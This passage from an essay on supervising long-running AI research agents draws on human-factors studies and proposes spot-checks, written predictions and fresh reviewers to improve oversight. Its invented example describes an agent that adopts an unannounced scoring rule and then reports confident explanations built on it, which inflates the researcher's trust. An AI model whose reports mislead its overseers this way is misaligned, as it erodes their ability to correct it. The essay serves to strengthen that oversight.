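Sixteen people built a web application and generated a video, with and without Sidecar. When they used Sidecar, they switched away less while waiting and felt more involved in the agent's work. They also noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. Similarly, an operator who learns about a scoring rule five minutes after the agent adopts it can change the rule before any experiments depend on it.

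Participants reported a higher mental workload from the extra attention, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions that looked too many steps ahead were the most tiring. The interviewees had said earlier that they wanted help they could ignore, not pop-ups, which fits St. John and Smallman's advice to keep notifications unobtrusive.

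Sidecar's comparison condition gave people nothing to do during the wait, so some of the benefit may have come from having something relevant to look at. The method also suits people who stay nearby. During an eight-hour run, operators would have to choose to look at the list, and they couldn't do that while asleep.

### Giving the operator some of the work

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. In three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, participants did two tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they had to catch the engine faults that the automation missed.

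In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In one group everyone did this, and in another only those who had been catching too few of the automation's failures did. A comparison group left the task automated throughout. All the groups caught few failures at first, but the two groups with a manual period caught significantly more after it.

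In the middle of this experiment, participants practiced by hand the same task they later had to supervise. An operator can't take over an agent's whole job for ten minutes, but could do a small piece of it. The researcher might grade a few of the benchmark answers by hand and compare the grades with the agent's. In the last section's invented figures, the scoring rule discarded 31% of the answers produced with chain-of-thought prompting. If the researcher graded five of the chain-of-thought answers, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one discarded answer would be $1 - 0.69^5$, or about 84%. With ten answers, it would be about 98%. The researcher would then see a half-right answer with a score of zero and have a reason to ask about the rule, even if no briefing had mentioned it.

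It is unknown whether this would also make people better at supervising agents afterward. The experiment lasted 90 minutes and tested a simple monitoring task, and during a long run the operator's attention has more time to lapse again.

### When updates strengthen a shared mistake

All these methods assume that an update brings the operator closer to the truth. Lou and colleagues dispute this for agents that revise their plans and aims as they work, arguing that repeated updates can worsen a mismatch between the operator's intentions and the agent's work, even while the two appear to match.

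The agent may revise its understanding of the task faster than the operator can follow. An early choice can limit later options, so a small misunderstanding spreads through the steps that depend on it. Each intermediate result can look reasonable given the one before, so the operator has no obvious point at which to object. The operator's feedback is also partly a response to what the agent has already said, so the agent may be learning partly from its own output.

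Suppose the agent reports in a midnight briefing during the overnight run that chain-of-thought prompting doesn't help on one benchmark. The researcher replies, "Find out why it doesn't help there." The agent takes this as agreement and runs five experiments to explain a failure that the scoring rule created. In the next briefing, it presents a well-supported explanation, and the researcher becomes more confident.

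The researcher mistakenly counts each briefing as new evidence. Suppose they start out 50% confident that the finding is real, and a supporting briefing is twice as likely if the finding is real as if it isn't. One briefing should raise their confidence to 67%. If five briefings repeat results that all depend on the same scoring rule, their confidence should stay at about 67%. Treating the five as independent would raise it to 97%.

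Lou and colleagues argue this from theory and present no new data. They cite studies in which early algorithmic advice anchored people's thinking, but no measurement of how often repeated briefings make an operator's beliefs worse. Their argument means that a briefing needs some way to expose errors that the agent and operator share. It isn't a reason to brief operators less often, since an operator who receives no updates keeps any false belief they started with.

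One remedy is to run a check whose result could differ if the shared belief is wrong. If the belief depends on a scoring rule, grading some answers by hand can expose an error that another experiment with the same rule would repeat.

Operators can also write down what they expect a briefing to say before they open it. If the researcher has written that prompting should raise the score by about ten points, a report of no improvement will be surprising and need explaining. Without a written prediction, they might easily think of reasons to have expected that result. Control-room staff do something similar when they study the displays and logs before listening to the outgoing shift. But a prediction based on the shared mistake may seem to come true, as when the *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer found a radar target where he expected a buoy.

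The third remedy is a reviewer who has not followed the run. Patterson and colleagues cite research in which people with a fresh perspective were better at detecting when others had fixated on a wrong explanation. The eight changes of watch on the *Royal Majesty* showed that being new isn't enough, and the shuttle controllers' questions suggest that newcomers mostly try to understand what they are told. A reviewer who starts with the agent's summary may also adopt its assumptions. It would be better to give reviewers the research question and a sample of the raw answers first, so that they must decide how to score a half-right answer before they learn what the agent decided.
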